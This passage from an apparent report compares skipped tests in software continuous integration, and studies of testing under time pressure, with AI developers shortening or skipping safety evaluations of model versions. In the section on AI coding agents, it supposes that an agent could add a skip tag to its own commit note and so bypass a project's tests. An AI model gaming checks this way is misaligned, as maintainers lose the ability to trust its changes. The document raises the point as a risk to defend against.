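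Staff may now be more reluctant to talk. At the start of October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch et al., 2026), an opinion piece, quotes OpenAI as saying they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". The three researchers deny acting outside their jobs in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, and say that former colleagues are now afraid to speak. Both sides have an interest in their own version, and OpenAI may have had good grounds for the firings. If reports of shortened tests become rarer in the next year or two, fear of dismissal could be one reason and better testing another.

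OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced a pilot in which METR, Apollo Research and two other outside organisations examine OpenAI's models and safeguards from inside the company. The pilot includes procedures for talking to employees and for settling disputes. An assessor who can ask staff which tests they wanted and didn't get could learn about cases that the press never reports.

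## Records of skipped tests in ordinary software projects

Press reports can't show how often AI developers cut tests short, but ordinary software projects keep better records. Many of them use continuous integration (CI), in which a server builds the software and runs its tests each time a developer submits a change. A developer who thinks a change doesn't need this can type "[ci skip]" in the note that accompanies it, and the server won't build or test that change.

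The note stays in the project's history with the developer's name, the date and the change, and anyone can read it if the project is open source. Researchers can count how often developers decided that their own work did not need testing. Neither Anthropic's policy nor OpenAI's framework requires a similar public record of model versions that did not get a full evaluation.

### What developers skip

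Abdalkareem, Mujahid and colleagues (2018), in *Which Commits Can Be CI Skipped?*, searched the histories of 392 open-source Java projects that used the Travis CI service. They found the tag for skipping tests on 1,813 changes in 58 projects. The average project skipped 0.45% of its changes. Among those 58 projects, the average was about 3%, and one project skipped a third of its changes.

One researcher read all 1,813 changes and sorted them by what the developer had altered. A second researcher independently sorted 317 of them, and the two agreed almost completely.

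| What the developer changed | Skipped changes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Documentation, images and other non-code files | 943 | 52.0% |
| The version number, before a release | 274 | 15.1% |
| Comments in the code | 109 | 6.0% |
| Housekeeping files, such as lists of files to ignore | 68 | 3.8% |
| The layout of the code | 21 | 1.2% |
| The code itself | 191 | 10.5% |
| Build settings | 112 | 6.2% |
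| The tests | 18 | 1.0% |
| Other or unclear | 190 | 10.5% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because some changes belong in more than one row. The first five rows are changes that shouldn't affect how the program runs. Allowing for the overlap, between 72% and 78% of the skipped changes fell only in these rows. Most of the rest changed something that a test could have checked.

Abdalkareem and colleagues turned the first five rows into rules that a computer can apply. One rule skips the tests if every file in the change has an extension such as .txt or .png. Another strips the comments from the old and new versions of the code and skips the tests if the remaining code is identical.

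In ten other projects whose developers often used the tag, the rules picked out an average of 68% of the changes that the developers had skipped. On average, 57% of the changes the rules picked out had been skipped. The results varied a lot between projects. In one, the rules found only 26 of 134 skipped changes, because most of the other skipped changes involved code, outside libraries or settings.

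These scores measure how well a rule matches the developers' decisions, so a high score doesn't show that the rule is safe. If a developer skipped the tests on a change that broke the program, a rule that would have run them loses points.

### How many of the skips were harmless

Abdalkareem and colleagues judged the skipped changes by type, so we can only infer that the harmless-looking ones did no harm. In *Which Builds Are Really Safe to Skip?*, Jin and Servant (2022) checked this inference indirectly. They took 82,427 builds (full runs of the CI process) from 100 projects, and 13,464 of those builds had failed. They then counted the failures among the builds that the rules would have skipped.

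Every rule would have skipped some builds that failed. Changes to comments or layout hardly ever failed, but they were so rare that skipping them would have saved little. Changes to housekeeping files failed most often, at a median of 11% across projects. A typical project that applied all the rules would have skipped 22.3% of its builds and caught only 81% of its failures. In the median project, the skipped builds failed 96% as often as builds in general, so the rules were barely better at avoiding failures than skipping builds at random.

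This is less serious than it sounds, because at least 64% of the failing builds under each rule came straight after another failure. If a developer corrected the spelling in a help file while the program already had a fault, the build failed again because the fault was still there. Skipping the tests on that correction did not hide a new fault.

But some of the failures were new. One developer changed only a comment and still broke the build, because the comment linked to a piece of code by the wrong name. Build scripts, which contain the server's instructions for assembling the program, count as non-code files under the rules. Developers had changed them in 37% of the failing builds in that group. CrowdStrike made a similar mistake with its configuration data.

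About three-quarters of the recorded skips looked harmless, and most of those probably were. A more exact count of the harmless ones would require running the skipped tests.

### Replacing the developer's choice with a prediction

A project can also take the choice away from the developer and let a program predict which builds will pass. Jin and Servant (2020), in *A Cost-efficient Approach to Building in Continuous Integration*, describe one such program, SmartBuildSkip. It works as follows:

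1. Before each build, SmartBuildSkip predicts whether the build will pass, using features of the change and the project. It has learned from past builds which features tend to come before a failure.
2. If it predicts a pass, it skips the build, and the change waits for the next one.
3. If it predicts a failure, the server runs the build. If the build passes after all, SmartBuildSkip goes back to predicting.
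4. If the build does fail, SmartBuildSkip stops predicting and has the server run every build until one passes.

The last step works because failures often occur consecutively. In the median project, 52% of failures directly followed another failure. SmartBuildSkip's training also makes it more cautious by giving a failed build 20 times the weight of a successful one.

Jin and Servant used the records of 359 projects to test a method for skipping builds. Its most cautious setting skipped a median of 30% of builds and delayed the detection of a median of 15% of failing builds, typically by one build. A more aggressive setting skipped 61% of builds and delayed the detection of 27% of failing builds by two builds.

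A missed failure usually does little harm here. The server always builds the whole program, so the next build includes the untested change and any fault in it. Developers find out a little later and have more new code to search for the cause. In a project with 1,000 builds, of which 120 fail (about the typical rate), SmartBuildSkip at its cautious setting would save roughly 300 builds and delay the discovery of 18 failures, or about 17 builds saved for each delay. The project therefore benefits unless finding a fault one build late is worse than running 17 extra builds.

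Jin and Servant later built PreciseBuildSkip for developers who want to miss fewer failures. It combines the skip rules with warning signs, such as a failure in the previous build or a change to a build script. They compared it with the earlier methods on the same 100 projects, and SmartBuildSkip did worse than it had in 2020.

| Method | Builds saved (median) | Failures caught (median) |
|---|---|---|
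| The rules based on developers' own skips | 22.3% | 81% |
| SmartBuildSkip, cautious setting | 18.6% | 87% |
| Safest earlier method | 5.2% | 96% |
| PreciseBuildSkip, safest setting | 5.5% | 100% |
| PreciseBuildSkip, moderate setting | 12.9% | 96% |
| PreciseBuildSkip, loosest highlighted setting | 34.8% | 81% |

At its safest setting, PreciseBuildSkip cut the share of failing builds wrongly skipped from a median of 4.1% to 0%. Because this is a median, the tool could still have missed failing builds in up to half of the projects. Jin and Servant chose the setting because it was the loosest one that missed nothing in the median project, so it may do worse on projects it has not seen. To reach this level of safety, the server still has to run about 19 out of 20 builds.

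When a threshold determines which tests are skipped, the person who sets it decides for every change at once, instead of the developer deciding for each one. The person setting the threshold has no particular change to defend, but if they are responsible for the computing bill and not for the bugs, they will probably set it to skip too many tests.

Facebook used prediction to choose individual tests instead of whole builds. Facebook's *Predictive test selection* explains that the company's engineers all work from one main copy of the code, so a fault in it can affect everyone. Facebook's system therefore tests each change before it joins the main copy. *Targeted Test Selection Approach in Continuous Integration* (2025) says the system's predictive model uses each test's past results, how often the changed files are edited and by how many people, and how closely the code under test depends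 on those files.

The system halved the cost of testing. It could miss up to 5% of individual test failures, but Facebook reports that it caught more than 99.9% of faulty changes before other engineers saw them. It probably caught a larger share of faulty changes than of test failures because a faulty change often makes several tests fail, and the system only has to catch one of those failures to flag the change.

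### Tests that developers never run

The skip tag records only the times a developer explicitly declines a test. To study what developers do the rest of the time, *When, How, and Why Developers (Do Not) Test in Their IDEs* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2015) monitored 416 volunteers for five months through a plug-in in their code editors. Only 68 of them ran any tests in the editor.

*Developer Testing in the IDE* (Beller, Gousios and colleagues, 2019) extended the study to 2,443 developers, four editors and two and a half years. It found that 17% of the projects had tests that the developer could run in the editor. In those projects, developers ran a test in only 8% of their working sessions.

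When developers registered a project, they also estimated how much of their time they spent on tests. In the first study they guessed 48%, but the plug-in recorded 25%. In the second they guessed 49%, but the recorded average across projects was 28%. The developers of 574 projects also said they practised test-driven development, writing each test before the code it checks, but the plug-in found signs of it in only 47 of those projects.

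The plug-in did not record tests that developers ran from a command line or left to the CI server, so the 8% doesn't mean that the rest of the work went untested. Some developers of the Eclipse editor, for example, leave tests to the server because running them would make their own machines unusable. On the other hand, Beller and colleagues recruited many of their volunteers by advertising reports on testing habits, so other developers may well test less.

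Lack of time doesn't obviously explain these results. Half of the recorded test runs finished within half a second, and developers did not run quick tests more often than slow ones. Beller and colleagues suggest that developers tell themselves "this change cannot possibly break the tests". In the formula's terms, C was close to zero, but the developers believed that p was zero too. We can't rule out lack of time from the record, because developers may leave their slowest tests to the server. But if overconfidence is the cause, giving the decision to someone without a deadline will help only if that person is also less confident.

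Developers seem to leave tests unrun, or perhaps unwritten, much more often than they explicitly skip them. In the second study, 57% of projects showed no work on tests in the editor, while Abdalkareem and colleagues found the skip tag on less than half a percent of an average project's changes. OpenAI's and CrowdStrike's accounts of their own failures fit this pattern.

### Changes written by AI agents

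AI coding agents now submit changes to many of these projects. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) examined 33,000 pull requests from five agents. A pull request is a proposed change that a project's maintainers can accept or reject. Those not accepted tended to be larger and to touch more files, and they often failed the project's CI checks. *Why Are AI Agent-Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (Alam, Mondal and Roy, 2026) studied 8,106 attempts by agents to fix a problem. The most common obstacles among the unsuccessful attempts were failed tests and another pull request that had already solved the problem.

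These results come from tests that ran, so they don't show how often agents skip tests. They do suggest that the tests stop many faulty changes, and a project that skipped them to keep up with the volume of changes would lose that protection. The skip tag is only text in a note, so an agent that writes its own notes could add one. A project that lets agents submit changes would be wise to refuse any change that hasn't passed its tests, even if the note contains a skip tag.

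### How far the comparison goes

Skipping a software test usually only delays it, because tests of the next build cover the same code. With an AI model, people may be using the untested version in the meantime. Suppose a company releases M4.1, the hypothetical biology update, without a full evaluation. Six months later, a full evaluation of its successor finds a dangerous skill in biology. M4.1 probably had the skill too, and customers have been using it for those six months.

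Software failures are also common enough to learn from. Jin and Servant had 13,464 failed builds. But in the worked example, only 6 of the 888 versions that passed the quick test had a serious flaw, and the full evaluation finds 90% of flaws. So a company would have to run full evaluations on about 160 versions that passed the quick test to expect to find one flaw. At five evaluations a year, that would take more than 30 years.

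Even large software projects can lack records of earlier failures. *Predictive Test Optimization Without Historical Failure Data* (Jungwirth, Nömmer and colleagues, 2026) reports that 39% of the tests that failed in BMW's self-driving software and two other large programs had no earlier failure on record. Failure records can also mislead. In another program, JabRef, more than 90% of 1,065 recorded failures came from flaky tests, which can pass or fail on the same code. AI evaluation results can be just as hard to interpret, as METR found with GPT-5.6 Sol.

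Jungwirth and colleagues propose training a model to rank tests using past edits instead of past failures. Developers often edit a test in the same change as the code it checks, so the model learns which tests and code tend to change together. When someone changes that code again, the model ranks the related tests first. It averaged 0.88 on a scale where random ordering scores about 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores close to 1, compared with 0.93 to 0.98 for models trained on past failures.

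An AI developer could borrow this idea because it doesn't require data from past disasters. Evaluators could list the kinds of training material and tools that bear on each danger, and the company could run the biology evaluation whenever a team adds something on the biology list. The laboratory manuals in M4.1 would trigger that evaluation even if the model's average scores had barely changed. However, the method did badly on two BMW changes where the failing test covered a large part of the program and almost nobody had ever edited it. The method may therefore be better at picking a specialised evaluation than at deciding when a model needs a broad one.

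These success rates don't carry over to AI, because a missed flaw can do far more harm. SmartBuildSkip saved about 17 builds for each failure it delayed, which is worthwhile when a delay takes an hour or two of a developer's time. In the worked example, skipping the full evaluation after a clean quick test saves 148 evaluations for each flawed version released, a much higher ratio, but it still loses money because each flaw does $5 billion of harm. Similarly, catching 99.9% of faults could be excellent for a website but not good enough for a model that might help someone make a weapon.

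The evidence against exempting whole categories of change is more useful because it doesn't depend on how much harm a failure does. Developers had sensible reasons to think changes to non-code files were safe, but some of those changes still broke the build. An AI company that exempts fine-tuned or quantized versions could check its reasoning by fully evaluating a few of them at random. It would rarely find a dangerous model this way, but it would soon learn whether the quick test underestimates what these versions can do.

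The prediction tools also record what they have skipped. In Jin and Servant's tests, the size of a skipped change was added to that of the next one, so the total grew over a series of small changes until the server ran a build. Anthropic's earlier policy treated small improvements in much the same way. Adding up skipped changes doesn't require frequent failures, and a company could do it with any measure of how much a model has changed.

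Beller and colleagues' results are a reason to ask AI companies for logs as well as estimates. Their volunteers had little to gain by exaggerating, but still estimated their testing time at nearly twice the recorded figure. A company that says it tested a model thoroughly may sincerely overestimate its testing just as much. Records of when evaluators had access and how many hours they worked would be better evidence.

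The skip tag may be the easiest practice for AI companies to copy. A company could require a short log entry for every version it releases without a full evaluation, giving the version, the reason and the name of the person who decided. An auditor could count the entries and pick some to investigate. The release system would also have to block any version with neither a full evaluation nor an entry, or the log would miss versions that nobody had thought about.

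## Experiments and surveys on testing under time pressure

A log of skipped tests would show who skipped them and the reasons they gave, but not whether they would have run the tests with more time. To find out, researchers have compared the work of people who were hurried with that of people who weren't, and have asked developers and testers how deadlines affect them. In experiments, hurried people usually get more done per hour, sometimes with no measurable loss of quality, but in surveys and interviews, developers often say that deadlines make people skip tests and reviews entirely.

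### A reward for finishing early

Mäntylä, Petersen and colleagues (2014), in *Time Pressure*, gave 54 software engineering students at Aalto University in Finland the written requirements for a computer system. The students looked for mistakes in the requirements, such as conflicting rules, while writing outline test cases for the system. Most of them did this twice, once under time pressure and once without it, first for a cash machine and then for an online shop. This gave the researchers 97 results to compare.

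None of the students had a fixed time limit. In the hurried condition, the researchers multiplied each student's marks by a number that fell with every minute: 1.4 after 25 minutes, 1 after 45 and 0.6 after 65. They preferred this to a limit because a limit can overwhelm slow workers while fast ones barely notice it. The scheme also resembles a delayed launch, where each extra day has a downside but nobody is forced to stop.

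| Average result | Hurried | Not hurried |
|---|---|---|
| Defects found | 4.32 | 4.77 |
| Test case score | 23.61 | 23.50 |
| Defects found per hour | 5.90 | 4.32 |
| Test case score per hour | 32.51 | 22.74 |

The hurried students were 37% more productive at finding defects and 43% more productive at writing test cases. Chance could easily explain the differences in the first two rows, so Mäntylä and colleagues found no clear loss of quality. However, the data are also compatible with a moderate drop in the number of defects found. Students who spent longer found more defects, and Mäntylä and colleagues think that pressure lowers the number only by shortening the review, without making people worse at it. The researchers did not record how serious the missed defects were, which would matter a great deal in a safety evaluation.

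The scheme also left students little to gain by cutting corners. A student who handed in a blank page after five minutes would have earned nothing for quality, even with the 1.8 multiplier. By contrast, a product lead who skips a full evaluation still gets credit for launching on time.

### More time, and more of the same tests

People can also use their testing time badly. Confirmation bias in software testing is the habit of checking that a program does what its specification requires and neglecting everything the specification leaves out. *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, by Salman, Turhan and colleagues, repeats an experiment on whether time pressure makes this habit worse.

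In the original experiment, 42 master's students at the University of Oulu in Finland wrote test cases for a music app that recommends artists and plans trips to their concerts. Half had 30 minutes and heard reminders of the time left, while the other half had an hour and no reminders. People in a pilot had needed about 45 minutes.

The researchers then sorted the test cases into two kinds. A "consistent" test checks something the specification states, for example that a phone number field rejects letters. An "inconsistent" test checks something it doesn't mention, such as whether that field accepts a plus sign.

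Every student covered a larger share of the possible consistent tests than of the inconsistent ones, even though their lecturers had specifically encouraged them to think of inconsistent tests. Time pressure did not significantly change this balance. The students with an hour wrote 197 usable tests, and those with half an hour wrote 174. All but two of the 23 extra tests were consistent. Six of the 21 students who had an hour finished early.

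Doubling the time therefore produced hardly any more tests of the unexpected. If AI evaluators behave the same way, giving them four weeks with M4.1 instead of nine days would mostly get the company fuller answers to questions it had already thought of.

However, more than 80% of these students had less than six months' experience of testing. Even with plenty of time, they wrote so few inconsistent tests that pressure could hardly reduce the number. With 21 people in each group, the researchers could also have missed a moderate effect. Salman and colleagues ran three replications, so the original null result should not be considered final.

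Working testers see it differently. *What Leads to a Confirmatory or Disconfirmatory Behavior of Software Testers?*, based on interviews with twelve of them, lists time pressure among the causes of confirmatory testing and experience among the things that counteract it. This could be compatible with the experiment if experienced testers write disconfirmatory tests only when they have time, while novices don't write them in either case. But the testers may also be blaming time pressure for a habit they would have anyway.

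*Effect of Time-pressure on Perceived and Actual Performance in Functional Software Testing* (Salman and Turhan, 2018) used the same app and two time limits with 87 students from two years' classes. The first year's students seem to be those from the original experiment, so the two results are not independent. Students with half an hour came up with a smaller share of the possible tests, but there was no significant difference in how well the two groups thought they had done.

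People who had half the time in this experiment felt about as successful as everyone else, which is probably the most useful result for judging a shortened safety evaluation. A member of OpenAI's preparedness team said that one week had been enough to finish the tests on GPT-4o. He may well have been sincere, but his impression may not show that the time was sufficient.

### What 102 papers have in common

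Kuutila, Mäntylä and colleagues (2019) give the broadest summary of this research in *Time Pressure in Software Engineering*. They examined 5,414 sources and kept 102 papers, including experiments, surveys, case studies and analyses of company records. They conclude that time pressure generally makes developers more efficient but lowers the quality of their work.

That conclusion rests partly on a count of the papers that measured results:

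- **Efficiency:** seven papers reported that pressure improved it, two that it did so up to a point, and two that it reduced it.
- **Quality:** nine papers reported a loss and three a gain.

The count includes differences that could easily be due to chance. The experiment with the cash machine and the online shop appears on both sides of the quality count, because hurried students found 0.45 fewer defects and scored 0.11 more on their test cases. Kuutila and colleagues ignored the usual cut-off for statistical significance because several results that fall just short of it can add up to good evidence if they point in the same direction. That is a fair reason, but a simple count gives a tiny difference the same weight as a large one. They also warn that researchers who find no effect may be less likely to get their results published.

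Like Mäntylä and colleagues, they suspect that quality falls mainly because people spend less time on the work. If so, a company could make up some of the loss by adding people. *More testers* (Mäntylä and Itkonen, 2013) studied this in an experiment on manual testing with 130 participants. Testers with restricted time each found fewer defects, but more per hour. A project that pooled the results of several hurried testers could find 71% more defects for the same total effort, although someone would have to sort out the duplicates. Mäntylä and colleagues later acknowledged that the two groups had not worked under equal conditions.

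A company with little time for testing could apply this to red-teaming by having several groups attack a model at once. This approach works less well for tasks that people can't speed up or divide. Kuutila and colleagues describe an experiment by Topi and colleagues in which participants wrote database queries. Those with less time did not work any faster and got fewer queries right. A biology trial is an extreme case, because researchers can't make cells grow faster to meet a launch date.

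Most of the measured results in the review show people working more efficiently under pressure, but in most of the models that companies use to estimate costs, a compressed schedule increases the total work. Kuutila and colleagues don't resolve this contradiction, but they suggest that both may be right over different periods. A hurried team saves time this month, and somebody later spends more time repairing its mistakes, which an hour-long experiment is too short to measure.

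### Whether anyone does the test at all

In all of these testing experiments, the researcher had already decided that the participants would do the task. Participants differed in how fast and how well they worked, but they could not skip the task. The product lead for M4.1, by contrast, decides whether to have a full evaluation at all. Measuring how many defects people find per hour reveals very little about that decision.

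Mäntylä and colleagues note that a laboratory experiment like theirs can't capture changes in how an organization tests its software. For example, when the makers of the Firefox browser moved to rapid releases, they reduced the scope of their regression testing, which checks that existing features still work. They also hired contractors and made less use of their large community of volunteer testers.

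Several of the papers that Kuutila and colleagues reviewed do concern work that people left out:

- Rahmandad and Weiss built a simulation of software development from interviews. In it, developers under pressure work harder, but they also begin to omit code reviews, tests of individual components and documentation.
- Ciolkowski and colleagues surveyed 226 people about software reviews, in which colleagues read each other's work to find faults. Time pressure was the most common obstacle, named by 75%.
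- Verner and colleagues studied failed projects. In six of eight, an overambitious delivery date had led people to omit quality checks, and the project then failed.

This evidence relates more closely to the decision about a full evaluation, but most of it depends on what people remember and are willing to say, and Verner and colleagues studied only failures.

Testing is especially vulnerable to time pressure because it comes last. If the designers take two weeks too long and the release date doesn't change, the testers lose two weeks. AI developers have the same problem when they can test the final model only between training and launch. A product team could therefore shorten the evaluation without deciding to, by finishing the model late.

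People at different levels of a company may also disagree about how much time pressure there is. In a study by Baddoo and colleagues, cited by Kuutila and colleagues, junior staff called lack of time the biggest obstacle to improving how their company made software, while managers considered it much less important. The study wasn't about testing, but it is a reason to ask evaluators, as well as the executives who set the date, whether there was enough time.

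Pressure doesn't always make people keep quiet, though. Park and colleagues found in an experiment that people under time pressure were more willing to report bad news and felt more personally responsible for doing so. In another experiment, Lee and colleagues found that high time pressure made people less likely to persist with a troubled project. Both results, which Kuutila and colleagues report, count against a simple reading of Austin's model, in which developers with impossible deadlines hide the problem. But an experiment can't easily reproduce what an employee risks by holding up a real launch.

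### Developers who deny that deadlines matter

Vassallo, Zampetti and colleagues surveyed developers at the Dutch bank ING Nederland for *Continuous Delivery Practices in a Large Financial Organization*. Of the 176 people they invited, 152 replied. Among those who answered a question about deadlines, 58% disagreed that they sometimes made poor implementation choices because one was near.

This result usefully balances the other surveys, but it has limits. The question was about how developers write code, so someone could truthfully deny writing bad code in a hurry and still leave out a test. The bank also hosted the survey on its internal platform, and Vassallo and colleagues acknowledge that fear of being judged may have affected the answers to this question.

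Time played a smaller role in the answers about testing. Asked about test-driven development (writing the tests first), 34% said they always used it, 33% used it only for certain systems, 22% did not use it and 12% used it when they had time. The most common reason for not using it was that it didn't suit many kinds of change, such as work on graphical interfaces (59%). A third said it took too long. The survey had no question about why people skipped tests they could have run.

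*An Empirical Characterization of Bad Practices in Continuous Integration*, by Zampetti, Vassallo and colleagues, catalogues 79 bad practices, based on interviews with 13 practitioners at six companies and 2,322 posts on the programming forum Stack Overflow. One of these practices is arbitrarily skipping steps just to make a failing build pass. Here the developer skips a check to get rid of an unwelcome result, rather than to save time.

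One interviewee said that skipping tests was always wrong. But when Zampetti and colleagues asked 26 other developers to rate the practices, 46% of the 24 who rated this one considered it a problem and 46% did not. The result surprised Zampetti and colleagues. The sample is too small for the exact percentages to mean much, but they suggest that some professionals regard skipping a failing check as an ordinary part of the job.

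This matters for AI because the formula in the theory section counts only the time a full evaluation takes. A product lead may also want to avoid what the evaluation would find, and extra weeks in the schedule would not remove that motive. If a full evaluation places M4.1 above the biology threshold, the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back, and the lead can avoid that by never ordering the evaluation.

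### Tests that someone else orders

None of these studies compares teams that decide on their own tests with teams whose tests someone else orders, and none of the participants are AI safety staff. The closest evidence comes from ING's reorganisation and from one of Zampetti and colleagues' interviews.

The bank ING used to have one department that changed its software and another that ran it. According to Vassallo and colleagues, the two departments conflicted because developers wanted to meet deadlines and operators wanted to prevent breakdowns. Separate teams did much of the testing and deployment by hand. The bank then automated much of the testing and made one team responsible for each application throughout its life, so the people who released it also had to keep it running. Between 2012 and 2014 the bank doubled its release frequency, to one release every four days.

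ING made the team bear more of the harm from a bad release, which raises s in the formula and is the opposite of creating an independent safety function. This is sensible when a failure wakes up the team that caused it, but it would do much less for M4.1, where the harm could fall on strangers a year later. The results Vassallo and colleagues report cover output, cost and speed, so they don't show whether the new teams caused fewer breakdowns. The automation could also account for much of the improvement.

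Developers may treat tests imposed from outside as all they have to do. In the interview, a developer told Zampetti and colleagues, "Our client dictates the quality gates. We have only to meet these gates." (A quality gate is a standard that software must meet before it can move to the next stage.) The client's requirement ensured that some checks took place, but Zampetti and colleagues list this attitude as a bad practice. Of the developers who rated it, 42% agreed and 29% disagreed. An AI company could have the same problem if its safety staff ordered a fixed set of tests and the product team, which knew about the new search tool, felt no need to suggest another.

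A company can also require time for testing and let the team choose the tests. Kuutila and colleagues describe a study by Staudenmayer and colleagues of a large software company that added buffer periods to its schedule. After several weeks of normal work, developers stopped writing code for a while, and managers did not assign them other tasks. Teams used the time to review their work and deal with unexpected problems. Teams with buffers kept to their schedules better and met their release dates. This result fits Austin's advice to plan with realistic dates, though teams that agreed to use buffers may have been better organised to begin with.

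Researchers could test directly and cheaply whether it matters who decides. They could show each participant a model version that had passed a quick test and offer a slower second test that usually finds nothing. Only some participants would lose money for each day of delay, and a hidden flaw would cost either the participant or a stranger. The researchers would then count how often each group ordered the second test. Students could take part first, but results from staff at AI companies would be more informative.
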